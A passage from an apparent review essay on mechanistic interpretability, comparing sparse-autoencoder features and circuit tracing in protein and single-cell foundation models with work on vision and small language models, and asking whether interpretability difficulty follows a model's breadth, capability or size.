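| | The layer's own 320 neurons | Dictionary of 10,240 features |
|---|---|---|
| Number that match a concept | 46 | 2,548 |
| Share that match a concept | 14% | 25% |
| Different concepts matched | 15 | 143 |

(Bulloni and colleagues give the number of matching features as 2,309, with the same 46 neurons and 143 concepts.)

Simon and Zou call the difference between 46 neurons and 2,548 features strong evidence for superposition. Much of that difference comes from the size of the dictionary, which has 32 times as many entries as the layer has neurons. The "neurons" are also entries in the transformer's running vector, so there was little reason to expect them to be readable. The increase from 15 concepts to 143 is more impressive, because several features for the same concept count only once. But 143 directions would fit into 320 dimensions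 without overlapping, so even this increase doesn't show superposition.

To check that the features came from training, the researchers shuffled the values within each of the model's weight matrices and repeated the procedure. None of the shuffled models' features matched a biological concept, though hundreds matched single amino acids. A feature for glycine may therefore reflect only the input, just as probes could read piece counts directly from AlphaZero's input.

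Across layers, Swiss-Prot concepts labelled fewer than 20% of the features. Simon and Zou had the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe 1,200 randomly chosen features from examples, then use the descriptions to predict each feature's highest activation in other proteins. The median correlation between predicted and true values was 0.72, and it hardly depended on how well a feature matched Swiss-Prot. This suggests that many of the unlabelled features have a consistent meaning. But Claude could see the database's information about each protein, and it did not predict where in the protein the activation would occur.

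Some of the features' apparent errors were gaps in Swiss-Prot. One feature, which detects a short pattern called a Nudix box, activated strongly in a protein that had no such label in Swiss-Prot, but another database, InterPro, lists the pattern there. Reviewers of *InterPLM* on the site PREreview asked whether an ordinary search for similar sequences would also have found the pattern. They also asked whether features for binding sites change in related proteins that have lost the ability to bind. If such a feature stayed active, its name would be misleading, because it would be responding to family resemblance rather than binding.

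Simon and Zou tested whether a few of the features affect the model's predictions. In collagen, every third amino acid is glycine, and three features activate on these regular glycines. They gave the model a short sequence with one glycine and a hidden position three places later. When they strengthened the three features at the glycine, the model gave glycine a higher probability at the hidden position. Strengthening features that respond to any glycine had no such effect. This is good evidence that the three features represent the repeating pattern, but the researchers chose the example because it was easy to measure. It is much less clear what the model should predict when someone strengthens a feature that detects an active site.

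### General patterns and family resemblance

*From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (Adams, Bai and colleagues, 2025) found that ESM-2 represents a protein with a mixture of generic features and features specific to one protein family. Like Othello-GPT's local rules, a family-specific feature can be reliable where it applies and useless elsewhere. This matters to a biologist who wants to use the model on a newly designed protein with no natural relatives. Simon and Zou cite evidence that protein models mainly store combinations of amino acids that evolved together, but they couldn't say how many of the features do this and how many do something more general.

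Gujral, Bafna and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations*, also found readable features. According to MIT's *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models*, a sparse autoencoder typically expands a protein's representation from about 480 neurons to perhaps 20,000. Several groups have reported similar results, so the readable features are unlikely to be an artifact of one setup.

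*Weird Features in Protein LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that biological language models contain unusual features that sparse autoencoders may not capture reliably or completely. The post compares the activations of ESM-C, a 300-million-parameter model, at every pair of positions in a protein.

Features can also help predict what a mutation does. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* counts the positions at which a mutation lowers a labelled feature, such as one for an ATP-binding site, below its normal level. The higher the count, the more function the protein loses in laboratory tests, even though the method doesn't train on those tests. These predictions about proteins are useful to biologists, but an auditor needs predictions about the model, especially about where it will be wrong.

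### Tracing circuits

Tsui, Talreja and colleagues (2026), in *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders*, tried to follow the computation in the same 8-million-parameter model. An ordinary transcoder uses the features of a single layer, while a cross-layer transcoder also uses those of all the earlier layers:

$$\hat{y}^{\,\ell} = b^{\ell} + \sum_{j=1}^{\ell} W^{j\to\ell} a^{j}$$

Here $\hat{y}^{\,\ell}$ is the imitation of layer $\ell$'s feed-forward output, $a^j$ contains the active features of layer $j$ (at most 16 out of 3,200), the matrix $W^{j\to\ell}$ carries their effect to layer $\ell$, and $b^\ell$ is a constant.

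Tsui and colleagues replaced the model's feed-forward parts with this imitation and tested it on two tasks. In the first, a simple classifier uses the model's final feed-forward output to decide whether a protein belongs to a particular family. In the second, a small network uses the same output to predict how mutations affect a protein, scored by the correlation between the predicted and measured rankings. To find a circuit, they ranked the features by estimated influence on the task and added them in small batches from most to least influential.

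| | Original model | All features | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein family (F1 score) | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Mutation effects (rank correlation) | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Share of original score, family | 100% | 89% | 79% |
| Share of original score, mutations | 100% | 82% | 74% |

The circuits contained 150 features on average for the first task and 167 for the second, less than 1% of the total.

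The 79% and 74% partly reflect the search method, which stopped once a circuit reached 70% of the original score, or as much as the full set of features could achieve. The small number of features needed is more informative. The family scores also look better than they are. A fifth of the proteins in each test belonged to the family, so a classifier that always answered yes would have an F1 score of 0.33. The circuits kept about two thirds of the original model's advantage over that baseline.

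The circuits also leave out attention. Tsui and colleagues copied the attention outputs from the original model, and performance fell substantially when they let errors from the imitation affect attention as well. Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between positions, so the circuits can't explain how the model detects interactions between distant amino acids, which are central to how a protein folds.

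One of the traced circuits recognises kinases. A first-layer feature for arginine (R) feeds a third-layer feature for the full HRD pattern. In the fifth layer, one feature marks the pocket that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies the phosphate, and another marks a nearby loop that holds ATP in place. These steps match what biologists know about kinases and show simple features combining into more complex ones.

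Another example is GB1, part of a bacterial protein that binds antibodies. Its tryptophan at position 43 stabilises the protein and helps it bind. When the researchers replaced this tryptophan with a different amino acid in the model's input, two tryptophan features switched off and a feature for contacts between water-avoiding amino acids weakened. They interpret this as explaining why the mutation is harmful. But they already knew the mutation was harmful, and a tryptophan feature would be expected to switch off at a position with no tryptophan.

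The circuits sometimes did better than the model they were meant to explain. On families where the original model's F1 score was below 0.5, it averaged 0.39 and the circuits averaged 0.43. For mutations, 37% of the circuits beat the original. Tsui and colleagues suggest that the circuits filter out noise, which could be useful in protein design. For an audit, doing better than the original is a drawback, because an explanation of a model should reproduce its mistakes. The imitation also has about 28 million parameters, compared with the original's 8 million.

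*Induction Meets Biology* (2026) looks at a narrower behaviour, detecting repeated stretches in a protein. In ESM-C, a circuit needed about 25% of the model's components to reach 85% faithfulness, the paper's threshold for how well a circuit must reproduce the behaviour. Tsui and colleagues count dictionary features instead of network components, so comparing the two results doesn't show whether repeats are harder to explain than kinases. The paper traced separate circuits for artificial repeats, identical natural repeats and approximate ones. Only the circuit for approximate repeats also worked well on the other two kinds, so studying only exact repeats would have missed some of the mechanism.

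These studies examine models that fill in gaps or represent existing proteins. Researchers have also begun to trace models that generate new proteins. *Circuit Tracing in Autoregressive Protein Language Models* (2026) extends cross-layer transcoders to one such model, ProGen3, which uses only some of its parameters at each step.

### Where the geometry is

ESMFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape. It first runs the protein's amino acid sequence through a version of ESM-2 with 3 billion parameters, then passes the result through 48 blocks called the trunk. The trunk keeps a "single representation", with 1,024 numbers for each amino acid, and a "pair representation", with 128 numbers for each pair of amino acids. For a protein of 200 amino acids, the single representation has about 205,000 numbers and the pair representation has about 5.1 million.

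Earlier work, such as *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), trained autoencoders on the ESM-2 part, which has no pair representation. In *Structure, Not Sequence*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained them on both representations at five points in the trunk. To find out what the trunk contributes, they trained probes on ESM-2's final-layer activations, with and without the trunk's features. The scores use the same scale as those for the Go terms, where 0.5 is chance.

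| What the probe predicts | ESM-2 alone | With trunk features |
|---|---|---|
| Whether two amino acids touch | 0.636 | 0.954 |
| Whether two paired strands run in the same direction | 0.873 | 0.959 |
| Whether an amino acid is in an active site | 0.978 | 0.984 |
| Whether an amino acid is buried inside the protein | 0.827 | 0.827 |

The trunk adds a lot of information about how amino acids are arranged relative to each other and almost none about individual ones. The result for strands is particularly convincing because the researchers compared only strands that were about equally far apart. Distance alone scored 0.511, so the features must capture more than closeness. Distances between amino acids were easy to read from the pair representation in the later blocks and almost absent from the activations for single amino acids. Someone could therefore understand every feature in ESM-2 and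 still miss the computation that predicts the protein's shape.

A language model named the features and sorted them into categories. It classed 91% of the pair features as geometric, compared with 57% of the single features. The 57% figure is unreliable, because it fell to 32% when the researchers used the prompt written for pair features. The 91% figure was more stable, rising to 99% under the prompt for single features.

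Liu and colleagues then traced which features influence later ones and compared the connections with known biochemistry, which supported about 73% of them. One supported connection runs from leucine, which tends to be buried, to contacts between amino acids that are far apart in the chain. One rejected connection runs from glycine and histidine to disulfide bonds, which only cysteine can form. This comparison can't establish which connections affect the model, because the model may have learned a correlation that makes no chemical sense, and a connection that makes sense may have little effect. In a direct test, deleting a feature changed the later feature it was connected to 1.42 times as much as a matched control change did. The connections are therefore real on average, but the test measured individual connections, not how much of ESMFold's prediction the whole circuit explains.

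The features also give some warning of errors. A linear probe on features from the trunk's last block explained 60% of the variation in how accurately ESMFold placed each amino acid, and 84% of the variation in ESMFold's confidence. Such a warning is closer to what an auditor needs than a list of named features. But ESMFold already outputs a confidence score for every amino acid, so the features would help only if they revealed errors that the score misses.

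Another of their tests shows how inaccurate a feature's name can be. The researchers applied their disulfide-bond detector to 201 proteins with no functional sites listed in the database. It flagged 1,121 cysteines as bonded, but only 594 of them had a possible partner close enough in the structure predicted by ESMFold. Some of those predictions may be wrong, but if the structures are right, an auditor who trusted the label would be wrong about nearly half of the flagged cysteines.

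### Are narrower protein models cleaner inside?

ESM-2 reads only amino acid sequences, but it learned from an enormous variety of natural proteins. If narrower models are easier to interpret, a model confined to antibodies should be easier to understand than ESM-2. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* examines a model close to this description, which predicts the temperature at which nanobodies (small antibody fragments) lose their shape.

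A sparse autoencoder split this model's activations into features without making its predictions worse. Features associated with high melting temperatures included known stabilisers, such as disulfide bonds, and amino acids that nobody had linked to stability. Experts still had to interpret each feature by hand.

The nanobody model was fine-tuned from a general protein model, so it may retain much of what it learned about other proteins, as with a chess tutor made from a language model. It also has a single output, so the researchers could find relevant features by checking which ones rose and fell with the melting temperature. That makes readable features easier to find, but it doesn't show whether the remaining features are cleaner than those of the general model.

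Model size also complicates the comparison. A revised version of *InterPLM* reports that an ESM-2 model with 650 million parameters captured many more interpretable concepts than one with 8 million. Both learned from the same broad range of proteins, so greater size did not make known concepts harder to find. It may even have made them easier to find, perhaps because the larger model had learned more biology. But a model with more interpretable concepts can also have many more unexplained features.

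As with chess, a fairer test would compare two networks of the same size, one trained only on antibodies and the other on all proteins, using the same antibody concepts for both.

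## What do expert vocabularies reveal, and what do they hide?

Perhaps the strongest reason to expect specialist models to be easier to interpret is that experts have already defined much of what these models learn. Stockfish's handwritten functions gave researchers labels for chess positions, and Swiss-Prot gave them labels for parts of proteins. Everyday language mostly lacks such definitions, so anyone who names a language model's feature usually has to trust their own judgement, or another language model's. Biologists compiled their databases from experiments that didn't involve the model being studied, so researchers can use the data to detect a wrong name.

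*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a good way to use this advantage. A language model proposes a biological label for a feature of Boltz-1, an open-source program that predicts protein structures. The researchers work out a prediction that would fail if the label were wrong, write it as a short Python script, and check it against curated annotations.

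The vocabulary comes from the domain rather than the network, so the same databases could also label the gene-related features of a general language model, though they would leave most of its other features unlabeled.

### Labelling the features of two cell models

When a gene is active, the cell makes RNA copies of it, and biologists can count each gene's copies in a single cell. Single-cell foundation models learn from these counts from tens of millions of cells, for example by predicting values that have been hidden. Two of the best known are Geneformer, which receives a cell's genes ranked by activity, and scGPT, which receives a value for each gene.

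*Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?* (2024) labelled some Geneformer features with terms from Gene Ontology, a catalogue of what genes do. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) trained autoencoders on every layer of both models and found 82,525 features in Geneformer and 24,527 in scGPT.

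As in the protein study, these totals mostly reflect the size of the dictionaries. Kendiukhov gave each dictionary four times as many entries as its layer has dimensions. Geneformer has 18 layers of 1,152 dimensions, so its dictionaries have 82,944 entries in total, and all but 419 were active at least once. The total is therefore weak evidence for the paper's claim that Geneformer represents at least 82,525 concepts in 1,152 dimensions.

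To label a feature, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes that activated it most and checked them for overlap with five databases. Gene Ontology, KEGG and Reactome group genes by function or pathway, STRING records which proteins interact, and TRRUST records the genes controlled by each transcription factor, a protein that switches other genes on or off. In Geneformer, 52.4% of features matched at least one entry, compared with 31.0% in scGPT. In individual layers, the rate ranged from 29% to 59%.

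Many matches look like textbook biology, such as a feature whose top genes all help cells divide. But the features reveal little about which genes control which. Kendiukhov ran Geneformer on cells in which experimenters had suppressed one of 100 genes, 48 of which encode transcription factors. At least one feature changed for 92 of the genes, but the changed features matched the known targets in the TRRUST database for only three of the 48 transcription factors. A second autoencoder, trained on more kinds of tissue, raised this to five, but none of the original three was among them, so some of these successes may be luck. TRRUST lists only a fraction of the real targets, which could make the model look worse than it is.

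*From Observation to Insight* (2026) calls the work on cell models "a more cautionary tale" than the work on proteins. It cites evidence that the cell models' attention patterns reflect which genes tend to be active together, and that these models don't beat simpler methods at predicting the effect of changing a gene.

### Tracing every feature in one layer

In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Kendiukhov (2026) also studied how features affect one another, by deleting a feature and measuring the change in later layers. The study began with 30 well-labelled features in each of four Geneformer layers. Some of the connections matched known biology, such as one from DNA repair to the response to DNA damage. Among connected pairs in which both features had labels, 52.9% shared at least one. Kendiukhov considers this far above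 chance because there are thousands of possible labels. But well-labelled features have many labels each (the DNA pair shared 113), so two of them can easily have one in common.

That study used only features with biological labels as starting points, so anyone who took its results to describe the whole network would conclude that the most influential features all have such labels. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) removed this restriction for one layer, deleting each of the layer's 4,065 active features in turn and recording the effects in three later layers. Eight of the 20 features with the most connections had no label, including F4518, which ranked third with 1,951 connections.

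The paper's figures don't support its conclusion that unlabelled hubs dominate the layer. Of all 4,065 features, 46.2% had no label, so 20 features picked at random would include about nine without one. Eight of the 20 hubs had no label. Whether a feature has a label seems almost unrelated to how connected it is.

Starting with labelled features didn't distort the average number of connections much either. In the selective study, a feature in this layer affected an average of 191 features in the next layer and 62 in the last. In the full trace, the averages were 171 and 63, although Kendiukhov used only a tenth as many cells per feature. The selection gave a reasonable estimate of connection density but missed some of the most influential features, which is a more serious error for an auditor than misjudging the density.

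Nobody knows what the unlabelled hubs represent. They might represent biology missing from the databases, or combinations of genes that help with prediction but have no biological meaning. They could also reflect how experimenters measured the cells, and there is some evidence that cell models rely heavily on this.

Zhang, Yang and Li (2026), in *Do single-cell foundation models need 512 dimensions for one number?*, trained a network similar to scGPT and approximated its prediction for gene $g$ in cell $c$ with a short formula:

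$$\hat{y}_{cg} = \mu_g + b_g + \sum_{k=1}^{3} v_{gk}\, u_{ck}$$

Here $\mu_g$ is the gene's average in the cell's dataset, $b_g$ is a fixed correction for the gene, $u_{c1}$ to $u_{c3}$ are three numbers describing the cell, and $v_{gk}$ is how strongly the gene depends on each number. The corrections alone reproduced 29% of what the network computed beyond the averages. Adding the three numbers raised this to 80%. Most of the improvement came from sequencing depth, which Zhang and colleagues measured as the number of different genes detected in the cell. In the original scGPT, cell type mattered more than depth.

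Pathway databases have no entry for sequencing depth, because it describes the experiment and not the cell. But a network learns from measurements, which reflect both, so a vocabulary that covers only the biology will miss the effects of the experiment. An auditor would want to find those effects, since a model that relies on sequencing depth may fail on data from another laboratory.

### What a match shows

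Kendiukhov decided whether an overlap was large enough to count with Fisher's exact test. If the background contains $N$ genes and a database entry lists $K$ of them, the probability that 20 random genes include at least $k$ from the list is

$$P(X \ge k) = \sum_{i=k}^{20} \frac{\binom{K}{i}\binom{N-K}{20-i}}{\binom{N}{20}}$$

With 20,000 genes and an entry that lists 200, the probability of a three-gene overlap by chance is about 0.001. Testing 5,000 entries of this size would produce about five such overlaps by chance for every feature. To limit such false matches, Kendiukhov used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which is designed to keep their expected share below 5%. In this example, a feature with a single match would need an overlap of five genes for that match to pass the correction.

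Geneformer's 43,241 labelled features had 336,067 matches in total. If only 5% of those matches were false and each false match fell on a different feature, more than a third of the labelled features would have a wrong label, although most of those would also have correct ones.

The correction also can't fix a bad comparison. Fisher's test assumes that every gene is equally likely to be in the top 20, but abundant genes may appear there because experiments detect them more often. When Zhang and colleagues controlled for abundance and detection in their network, none of 1,801 gene sets was overrepresented among the genes that depended most on the three cell-level numbers. They tested those numbers rather than Kendiukhov's features, so the result doesn't refute his labels, but it shows how much the choice of comparison can matter.

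A feature may also match a label for the wrong reason. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Hosokawa, Kawakami et al., 2025) examined Cell2Sentence, a language model trained further on cells written as lists of gene names. Of 20 randomly chosen features, seven responded consistently to particular genes or gene families. Many of the others responded to fragments of names. One was active on the letters "OL" in GOLGA4, GOLGA8A and GOLPH3. All three genes are named after the Golgi apparatus, a part of the cell, so a test based on top genes could easily label this a Golgi feature when it is responding to spelling. Geneformer and scGPT avoid this problem because they represent each gene as a single symbol, so in this respect a model built for one domain is easier to interpret than a language model adapted to it.

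Labels can also be too broad or too narrow. Geneformer's labelled features match nearly eight database entries each on average, partly because the entries overlap, and the test doesn't show which entry is closest to what the feature represents. The fifth most connected feature in the full trace is labelled "Herpes simplex infection", though the cells came from a leukaemia cell line and the experiment had nothing to do with herpes. The database probably lists ordinary human genes involved in the infection. Conversely, some of Cell2Sentence's features responded to a single gene, which is narrower than any pathway.

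Databases have gaps too. For example, one protein feature detected a Nudix box that the database didn't list. The gaps are uneven because biologists have studied some genes far more than others. Features for well-studied processes are therefore more likely to get a label, regardless of their importance to the network.

Even a correct label establishes only a correlation. To test whether labelled features affect the matching outputs, Kendiukhov deleted 50 richly labelled Geneformer features one at a time. The median feature affected the genes in its label 2.36 times as much as other genes. For scGPT the median ratio was 0.98, so the effect on labelled genes was no greater than on others, but Kendiukhov had replaced the real expression values with a constant in that test, which may have weakened the result.

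*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested the same step in small language models. The researchers labelled each feature with the next word (or word fragment) that was most overrepresented where the feature was active. This labelling test rejected all 16 meaningless features they had built to fool it. They then deleted 405 strongly matched features and checked whether the model became worse at predicting the labelled word in particular. It did for 45% of them, compared with 0.5% of control features. A strong match is therefore good evidence that a feature helps the model predict its labelled word, but in these models slightly more than half of the features with one failed the causal test.

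Some features may have functions that no list of concepts would include. Liu and Deng (2026) found in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* that only about a quarter of the features in two Gemma-2 language models promote a coherent group of output words. Others may influence which positions in the text the next layer's attention connects. Labeling features by the inputs that activate them would not reveal this role.

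### Comparing autoencoders with random ones

If a dictionary has enough entries, some will look meaningful by luck. To test how much luck can explain, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on language models while keeping some of the autoencoders' parts at or near random starting values. In one version, each dictionary entry kept a random direction, and training could adjust only the conditions under which the entry was active. In another, the weights that determine when an entry is active stayed random, apart from a trained threshold. A third version let the directions move, but only a limited distance from their random starting points.

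One measure was how well people or programs can name the features. A language model wrote a description of each feature from examples, and a second language model used the description to guess which of 100 new passages would activate the feature. Fully trained autoencoders averaged 0.90 on this test, and the version with limited movement averaged 0.88. Another measure used the single dictionary entry that best predicted a concept, such as a text's language or sentiment. At one setting, the trained dictionary and the one with fixed random directions both scored 0.70, compared with 0.50 for guessing. In a dictionary of 73,728 entries, a few will correlate with almost any concept.

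The trained autoencoder explained 85% of the variation in activations, compared with 79% for the random version with limited movement and only about 60% for the two with fixed random parts. Those two also did worse when the researchers used features to edit facts, scoring around 0.6 compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the other two.

The version that came closest to the trained autoencoders is also the least random. Training could change its directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. That leaves a good deal of room for learning, because a direction at that limit has the form $0.8r + 0.6u$, where $r$ is the random start and $u$ can be any unit vector at right angles to it.

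Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data with 3,200 known features. When some features were much rarer than others, three of four kinds of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variation but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common. The fourth kind, which Kendiukhov used for the cell models, recovered 43%. Kendiukhov's dictionaries were far smaller relative to the layer, so these percentages don't apply directly to the cell models. The bias towards common features is still a concern for audits, because the feature behind an unusual failure may be rare.

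The first version of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* concluded that current autoencoders "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The revised version concludes that the usual tests are too weak to establish whether they do, and calls this "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". The revision fits the evidence better because random dictionaries also pass these tests, so the results can't show that trained dictionaries have failed.

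Later work partly supports this. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Bright Liu found that autoencoders learn to reconstruct activations long before they settle on a stable dictionary. On a network for addition modulo 113, reconstruction stopped improving by the 20th pass through the data. At that point, dictionaries from different random seeds were no more alike than random ones. After more than 1,000 passes, their similarity was 2.44 times the random level. Researchers may therefore be stopping training too early, though two dictionaries can be similar and still both be wrong.

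In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked several of the usual tests on artificial data. Scores for predicting concepts from a few dictionary entries generally rose with the dictionary's true quality. On a test of removing misleading correlations, however, a perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of 35 trained ones. The first result is compatible with Korznikov and colleagues' findings, because a test can rank trained autoencoders correctly and still give random ones a high score.

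Expert vocabularies may make interpretations easier to check. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that features from untrained language models often get naming scores similar to those from trained ones. By contrast, Swiss-Prot annotations clearly separated the trained ESM-2 from Simon and Zou's shuffled copies. This contrast is the best evidence for the benefit of curated concepts, but it comes from different tests on different models. It also doesn't cover the other kind of control, a random dictionary on a trained network.

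### New words

A researcher who finds a feature like F4518 can leave it unlabelled, give it the closest existing label, or invent a name. Hewitt and colleagues recommend inventing a name because they worry that researchers tend to see what they hope to see. For example, OpenAI researchers named a unit in a language model the "sentiment neuron" because it tracked whether a review was positive. Calling it "sentiment-M" (M for machine) would remind people that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways not yet discovered.

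Hewitt and colleagues also think new words can provide a useful level of detail. A word for the exact position of every chair around a table would almost never be useful, while a word as general as "thing" conveys too little. They argue that even a complete map of features and connections wouldn't make such words unnecessary, since biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* and still don't understand it well. The 1.4 million connections from a single Geneformer layer somewhat support their argument.

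In one demonstration, researchers taught a language model new words by adjusting only the numbers that represent those words. One word controlled the length of the model's answers, and another made them more varied. A third stood for the model's own concept of a good answer, which the researchers could study by asking for answers of that kind.

But people can use a word to control a model without knowing what it means, and Hewitt and colleagues accept that referring to a concept is different from understanding it. A new word is also harder to check than an old one. A biologist can challenge the label "DNA repair" by pointing to repair genes that don't activate the feature, but no observation can disprove the label "F4518-ness" if it is defined as whatever activates F4518. The random baselines add to this concern, since people could invent plausible words for features that training did little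 to shape.

A new word therefore needs its own tests. People who have learned it could take the prediction test proposed for AlphaZero's concepts. Deleting the feature should have the effects that the word's definition implies. The feature should also reappear when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start, though Chanin cites a study by Paulo and Belrose in which only about 30% of features did. Researchers should first check whether the concept already has a name in a neighbouring field. If F4518 rose and fell with the number of genes detected in a cell, for example, they could use the existing term "sequencing depth".

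## Does difficulty follow breadth of task, capability or size?

A frontier language model is broad, capable and large, so any of these properties could explain why it is hard to interpret. The three explanations lead to different predictions about other networks.

| If difficulty follows | Small, weak specialist | Superhuman specialist | Large general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | easy | easy | hard |
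| Size | easy | depends on its size | hard |
| Capability, as Chris Olah sketched it | confusing, unless very simple | clean but alien | clear up to about human level |

Othello-GPT and Leela's chess networks are about as narrow as networks get, yet researchers can explain only parts of them, so breadth can't be the only thing that makes a network hard to interpret. Researchers understand the modular-addition network far better, and size might explain some of the difference, since it has about a hundredth of Othello-GPT's parameters, but its task is also much simpler.

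A larger network has more parts to examine, but each part is not necessarily harder to interpret. Each might even be easier, because a larger network has more room to keep its features separate.

### Olah's curve

In 2019, when Olah led an interpretability team at OpenAI, he used a rough graph of how easy models are to interpret as they get stronger. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub, 2019) explains his reasoning. Very simple models, such as linear regressions, are easy to interpret because anyone can read their coefficients. Somewhat stronger models are harder because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use confused substitutes instead. A weak image classifier, for instance, might have no clear concept of a dog's ear and rely on a jumble of fur textures and lawn. Concepts become crisp with more capacity, and Olah's example was that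 InceptionV1 was easier to interpret than the older AlexNet. He expected this improvement to continue until about human-level performance, and thought that beyond that level the concepts would stay crisp but become increasingly alien.

Olah called the post a pretty accurate description of his views, but its graph was a sketch that wasn't based on measurements. When a reader asked where AlphaGo Zero would fall on the graph, he replied that he could offer only "wild speculation" without examining the network. He guessed that the network had abstractions that human players lack, and hoped that people could understand them with effort. He took the downward slope at the end of the graph to mean that useful concepts take more and more work to learn.

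Daniel Filan, who later reviewed evhub's post, found the evidence from image classifiers weak. Filan argued that the classifiers' concepts look close to human ones, but people can't reason about a concept confidently without knowing how the network constructs it. Filan added that a concept can be easy to understand and still hard to find. People understand their own concepts easily, yet neuroscientists struggle to recover them from the wiring of a brain. A later forum post, *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, describes the graph as "vague intuition" and asks whether the dip in the middle exists for language models.

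Some results from game engines fit the far end of the curve. Stockfish's network assesses king safety in its own way, and grandmasters got better at puzzles based on AlphaZero's concepts after studying its solutions. But in a test of how well Go networks match human vocabulary, the stronger network did slightly better than the amateur-level one. The middle of the curve is easier to test because there are hundreds of image classifiers of different strengths.

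### Asking people to read single units

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, measured how well people could understand units from nine classifiers. A unit here is usually one channel of a layer, which responds to the same pattern anywhere in the image. The classifiers ranged in size from 6.8 million parameters (GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1) to 89 million.

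Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least. They then chose which of two new photographs activated the unit more, so guessing would give a score of 50%. For example, someone who has worked out that a unit detects striped fur should pick a photograph of a tiger over one of a teapot. The study tested about 84 randomly chosen units from each network, with 30 people judging each unit.

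People were right about 80% of the time for every network when the examples were photographs. Most differences between networks were not statistically significant, and people did worse on the newest designs than on GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old. ImageNet accuracy ranged from about 60% to 85%, but the more accurate networks were no easier to interpret. They were, if anything, harder when participants saw artificial images designed to excite the unit instead of photographs.

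This is evidence against concepts becoming steadily crisper, at least in single units. It also gives little support to the idea that size makes each unit harder to read, since a thirteenfold increase in parameters made only a small difference. The study didn't include AlexNet, so it didn't repeat the comparison Olah had in mind.

The 80% figure also overstates how clear the units are, because both test photographs came from the extremes of the unit's activity. When Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two of the networks with slightly less extreme photographs, from the 99th percentile of activation, scores dropped sharply. With artificial example images, they fell almost to chance. The units people understood well in the easy test weren't reliably the ones they understood in the harder test. People had learned what a unit responds to most strongly, which is only a small part of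 what it does.

The researchers estimated that running the human test on all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, a 2024 follow-up by Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, replaced the participants with a program that compares how similar the images look. The program's average scores for the networks correlated with the human scores at 0.98, and its scores for individual units correlated at 0.80. It also picked out units that people later found especially easy or hard.

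The program scored more than 70 million units in 835 classifiers. More accurate classifiers tended to have less interpretable units, the opposite of what Olah's curve predicts for this range. The same pattern appeared during training. But the 835 classifiers also differ in size, design and training data, so accuracy may not be the cause. Olah's idea could also still hold for features rather than single units. If a stronger network has crisp features but spreads each one across many units, tests of single units will make it look less interpretable than it is.

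### Larger language models

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, offer some evidence about size in language models. They looked for transcoder features that are effectively single neurons, reading from and writing to almost the same directions as one neuron of the original model. In the late layers of Google's Gemma models, such features accounted for 57.9% of all feature activity in the 1-billion-parameter model and 82.8% in the 27-billion-parameter model.

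The activity figures may mean that neurons in larger models are closer to the units researchers are looking for, but they may also reflect the transcoders' width, which was the same for every model even though larger models had more neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski use this mismatch to explain a similar rise in the share of dictionary entries that match a neuron. They also found that a neuron's strongest activations were about as consistent as a transcoder feature's, but its ordinary activations were noticeably less consistent. Zimmermann and colleagues had found the same weakness in image classifiers.

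There is also no sign in protein models that size makes features harder to interpret, since the larger ESM-2 model had more features that matched known biology. Large models are still slow to examine, but this seems to be more because they have many parts than because each part is harder to understand.

### A small network with unreadable neurons

Tiny language models trained on children's stories offer a test of whether small networks with limited subject matter are easy to read. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a set of five-layer models on TinyStories, a collection of short, simple stories written by GPT-4. In one version, each feed-forward layer kept the outputs of its eight most active neurons and set the rest to zero. They scored neurons with a naming test, in which a language model guesses from a neuron's description which passages activate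 it.

| Network | Neurons per layer | Score (0.5 is chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 256 | 0.565 |
| Ordinary, predicts text about as well as the sparse network | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Ordinary, as wide as the sparse network | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Sparse, eight neurons active | 8,192 | 0.866 |

The ordinary networks were small, weak and fairly narrow, yet their neurons were barely more readable than chance. This counts against both breadth and size as explanations. The result fits the dip in Olah's curve better, since these networks may lack the capacity to form clean concepts, and the wider ones scored somewhat higher. But the sparse network was far more readable than an ordinary one that predicted the stories about equally well, so capability alone doesn't explain why the ordinary network's neurons were confusing.

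Korznikov and colleagues also trained ordinary layers with fewer neurons to imitate the sparse ones. Each ordinary neuron combined about 150 of the sparse neurons, as one would expect if crowding were the cause. The sparse network avoids this by using eight times as many neurons per layer as the ordinary network that matched its performance.

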